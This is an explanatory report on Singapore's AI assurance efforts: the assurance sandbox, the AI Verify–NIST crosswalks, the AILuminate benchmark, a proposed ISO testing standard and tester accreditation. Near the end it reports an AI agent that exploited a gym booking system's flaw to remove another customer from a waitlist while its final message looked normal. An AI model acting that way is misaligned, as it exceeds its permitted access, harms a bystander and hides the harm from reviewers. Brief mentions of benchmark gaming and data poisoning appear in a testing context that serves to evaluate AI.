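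The sandbox keeps the pilot's basic design. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), outside firms run the tests and the results stay confidential, though participants publish limited details of their methods and difficulties. The organisers must also learn something new from each project, such as how to test an agent. Regulators may observe unless the company refuses, and nobody certifies the application at the end. These terms make it safer for companies to join but give the public less information.

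The pilot's tests were sometimes free, but sandbox testers may charge. IMDA and the Foundation were therefore working towards paying part of the deployers' costs. The subsidy could help smaller companies take part, though it would make it harder to tell how much deployers would pay for testing without it.

By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total appears to include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. In two of the new cases, the firm Asenion tested a hiring agent from impress.ai, and Knovel Engineering tested an accounting application from Earlybird AI that uses autonomous agents. Because the scores are confidential, outsiders cannot compare these agents with the pilot's simpler applications.

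Three deployers from the pilot, Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS, came back for further tests with different testing firms. This suggests they found the first round useful, although it does not show that their products became safer. The hospital's new application is a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and drug doses.

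## Shared tests and standards across borders

A company that tests its AI in Singapore may have to test it again to sell it elsewhere. Suppose a Singaporean firm makes a chatbot for banks. A local bank wants evidence based on AI Verify, an American bank wants it based on American guidance, and a third customer has its own questionnaire. The firm then pays for three sets of paperwork, and perhaps three sets of tests, for the same chatbot.

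One reason the AI Verify Foundation gave for matching AI Verify to American guidance was that it hoped to "reduce industry's cost to meet multiple requirements". Tao (2026), in *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust*, describes Singapore as a small country that leads in adopting AI and believes safe use depends on globally recognised standards. Much of the AI it uses also comes from abroad. The hospital in the assurance pilot, for example, built its summarising tool on Claude, an American model. A foreign developer has little reason to change a model for a test that only Singapore uses, but might do so if buyers in many countries asked for the same test.

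Kundu seems to have left it to ministers and agencies to make the public case for cooperation. Some of the work took place during his term, but the published accounts do not describe his role in it.

### Matching AI Verify to American guidance

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one governance framework to those of another. IMDA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published their first in October 2023. It covered NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. According to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, neither government had completed a crosswalk with another government before.

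The first table, from NIST (2023), matched AI Verify to broad categories of the American framework. The second, from NIST (2025), came out in May 2025. It covers generative AI and is detailed enough to match individual actions.

NIST's suggested action GV-2.1-005 is to protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that an organisation is breaking the law or endangering the public. The table matches this to process 1.6.1 of AI Verify, under which a company sets up ways to report harm from its AI, "including protection for whistleblowers". If the American bank asks about NIST's action, the chatbot firm can look up the code and hand over the documents it has already prepared for AI Verify.

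The two requirements differ slightly, though. As evidence for process 1.6.1, AI Verify lists documents showing how end users and other outsiders can report harm. A complaints form on the firm's website might satisfy that, but it would not help an employee who fears for her job, so the American bank would still need to read the documents.

The 2025 table also matches a single AI Verify process, Accountability 9.1.1, with NIST actions on independent evaluation, staff roles, acceptable use and user feedback. A firm that has completed this process should still check whether it has done all four.

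The crosswalk reduces paperwork more than it reduces testing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* notes that the 2023 version left out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them. A company can still use those tests to follow NIST's advice, for example by calculating how error rates differ between groups.

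NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* includes similar tables for Japanese and Korean guidance and for some international standards. In principle, a Singaporean firm could therefore use NIST's guidance to work out roughly where it stands with Korea's. But each table matches the guidance only loosely, so after using two of them the firm could easily end up with documents that don't address the purpose of the Korean guidance.

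### Building a benchmark with MLCommons

If the banks accepted the same test, the chatbot firm would not need to translate between frameworks. On 29 May 2024, the day before Singapore launched its generative AI framework, AI Verify Foundation signed a memorandum of intent with MLCommons, an engineering consortium of technology companies and researchers that builds AI benchmarks, to develop common safety tests for generative AI models. Ong Chen Hui, who chaired the Foundation's governing committee, signed for Singapore; Kundu had not yet joined the Foundation. According to the Foundation's *Collaboration with MLCommons*, developers could run an early version of the benchmark through Project Moonshot.

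The benchmark, now called AILuminate, tests a model with 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. Another AI model, the evaluator, checks whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, for example by helping someone plan an attack. MLCommons (2025) withheld the prompts and the evaluator from the models under test. A developer who has seen the prompts can train a model to pass the test without making it much safer.

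MLCommons turns the share of bad answers into one of five grades. Most of the grades depend on a comparison with a reference score, which comes from small models that anyone can download. Suppose the reference score is 1%, or 240 bad answers out of 24,000:

| Grade | Share of bad answers | Bad answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Fewer than 24 |
| Very good | Below half the reference | 24 to 119 |
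| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | Up to three times the reference | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than three times the reference | More than 720 |

A model with 300 bad answers would be graded "good". If MLCommons later switched to better reference models that gave only 120 bad answers, the same model would drop to "fair" without having changed. A "poor" model with 800 bad answers would still have answered almost 97% of the prompts acceptably. The grades are useful for choosing between models, but they don't show that a model is safe enough for a given job.

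They also apply to models, while Kundu wanted to test applications. A bank's chatbot could use a "very good" model and still quote the wrong interest rate.

### Why translation is not enough

MLCommons and the Foundation released a French version of AILuminate at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In May they published trial scores for Chinese, after working closely with the National University of Singapore. Both releases came during Kundu's term. MLCommons also used its work with the Foundation as the model for a partnership in India that plans a Hindi benchmark.

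A translated test can fail in several ways. An English insult translated literally may not offend anyone in Chinese, and a Chinese slur may be written with harmless-looking characters that sound like the offensive ones. A request that is criminal in one country may be legal in another. An evaluator trained mostly on English may approve an answer that any Chinese reader would recognise as hateful. The test's makers need local speakers to write prompts and check a sample of the evaluator's judgements.

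Countries that share a language can still differ in culture, so a Chinese-language test written in Beijing could easily miss Singapore's racial and religious sensitivities. IMDA's 2024 red-teaming exercise looked for cultural stereotypes in regional languages, and the memorandum with MLCommons likewise aimed at tests for different "languages, cultures, and value systems".

Local prompts make results harder to compare. If the French and Chinese tests use different questions, a model that fails 2% of each may not be equally safe in both languages, because the Chinese questions may be easier. Test makers can keep some prompts the same everywhere and write others for each place, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. In February 2026 MLCommons announced a wider assurance programme that is meant to include a framework for building benchmarks for particular regions and languages.

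### Singapore's proposal for an ISO standard

Singapore is also trying to get common testing methods into an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8. ISO and IEC publish international technical standards, and their members are national bodies. In April 2026, seven months after Kundu left the Foundation, Singapore hosted a meeting of their joint committee on AI, with more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint release with IMDA, calls the proposal the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. The proposal builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox that grew out of the pilot.

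The project is older than this announcement might suggest. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, a listing by the Serbian standards body ISS, shows that voting on the new proposal had already ended by 10 June 2025. Kundu still headed the Foundation then, though the listing includes no names.

According to the proposal in BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, methods for assessing systems that take text prompts and produce text are "fragmented today, with little consistency in how to conduct them". The standard would define terms and set requirements for these assessments. It would cover red teaming, its links with benchmarking, and how to interpret and document the results. Two testers who followed it should address the same main concerns and describe their work well enough for others to repeat it.

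It would not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts. One tester could send 200 prompts and another 20,000, and both might comply. Small tests can miss rare failures, so customers would still need to check each test's size before comparing results.

The proposal also leaves out some attacks, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Its focus on text is a bigger limitation now that companies are using agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to book a gym class in Australia and exploited a flaw in the gym's software to remove another customer from the waiting list. A tester who read only the agent's final message might have seen a normal confirmation and passed the agent.

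IMDA released a separate starter kit for agents in October 2026. It covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses and whether it stays within its permissions. Singapore's guidance therefore already goes beyond the standard the country proposed.

ISO's process is slow partly because many countries have to agree. A national body proposes a project, and the committee's members vote on whether to start it. A working group of experts then writes a draft. The members comment on it and eventually vote again before publication. ISO/IEC 42119-8 is a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses for subjects still under development. It needs fewer rounds of voting than a full international standard.

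In June 2026 ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* listed the project as an approved work item with a draft prepared by a working group. The vote on a final draft was still to come. For comparison, voting on the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), an overview of AI testing in the same series, ran from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and ISO published the document that November.

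### Accrediting the testers

Shared testing methods are of limited use to a bank that cannot tell which testers are competent. In May 2026 Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the Foundation runs. The Foundation's reason for the programme, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026), was that nobody had clearly defined what makes an AI testing firm qualified.

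To be accredited by the AI Verify Foundation, a firm must show that it can do the kinds of testing it advertises, which the Foundation checks against guidance such as the Starter Kit. According to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the Foundation also examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity to take on work, and expects a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

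On 14 October 2026 IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five firms in the accreditation programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Ng said that accreditation covers specific skills and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). A bank buying a test of an agent should therefore check what the firm's accreditation covers. The Foundation also warns that accreditation does not guarantee that the systems these firms test are safe, and that a test does not cover later changes to a system.

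At least four of the five firms had already worked in the pilot or the sandbox. This is unsurprising in such a small market, and they may well be the most experienced firms available. But Resaro was one of the Foundation's premier members as of July 2025, and those members set its strategic direction. The programme would be more convincing if a body without such ties assessed the applicants, or if the Foundation published its reasons for accepting each firm.

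Two concerns from Britain's debate over certifying AI assurance also apply here. According to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, the cost can put smaller providers at a disadvantage, and standards for such a young market may become too static. Singapore's free applications and yearly renewals partly address both concerns, but firms must still spend time preparing evidence, which is probably easier for PwC than for a start-up.

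### What common tests leave undecided

Suppose two banking chatbots go through the same good test, and one gives wrong answers 1% of the time and the other 3%. The bank now knows which is more accurate, but whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the chatbot is for. The bank or its regulator has to decide that, and two countries could reasonably reach different answers from the same result.

MLCommons makes a related criticism of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. The standard sets requirements for procedures and governance but does not specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risks are acceptable. MLCommons plans to offer a "risk label" that non-specialists can use when buying AI. The programme's backers include Google and Microsoft, so companies that sell AI are helping to develop a label that buyers may use to judge their products.

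Agreement on tests does not bind governments. The crosswalk connects two voluntary frameworks, and a firm selling in Europe must still comply with the EU's AI Act, regardless of its AI Verify results. Foreign regulators do not have to accept reports from testers that Singapore has accredited. ISO standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

In April 2025, researchers from several countries met at the Singapore Conference on AI, which lists Kundu as a participant, to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of that meeting and covers how to build trustworthy systems, assess their risks, and monitor and intervene in them after release. It also argues that rivals can cooperate on work that gives none of them much competitive advantage, such as risk evaluations. The agenda is useful, but it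 does not commit any government to fund the research or to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Supporters of informal standards can reply that formal standards need earlier work to build on. MLCommons reports that two recent documents in the ISO/IEC 42119 series cite its benchmarks as examples, and it is also contributing to Singapore's proposal. Governments can refer to such documents in law, a possibility that ISO and IEC mention in their drafts. A method that a few firms tried in the pilot could therefore become a legal requirement, although 42119-8 is still a draft and no government has yet referred to it in law.

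It therefore matters who writes the early versions. MLCommons quotes the saying that "standards are made by those in the room", and large technology companies can afford to send people to many meetings, while poorer countries often can't. Alongside the April 2026 meeting, Singapore and the American National Standards Institute held a training workshop on AI standards for members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association. If those countries help draft the standards, they will have a better chance of getting tests that work in their own languages.
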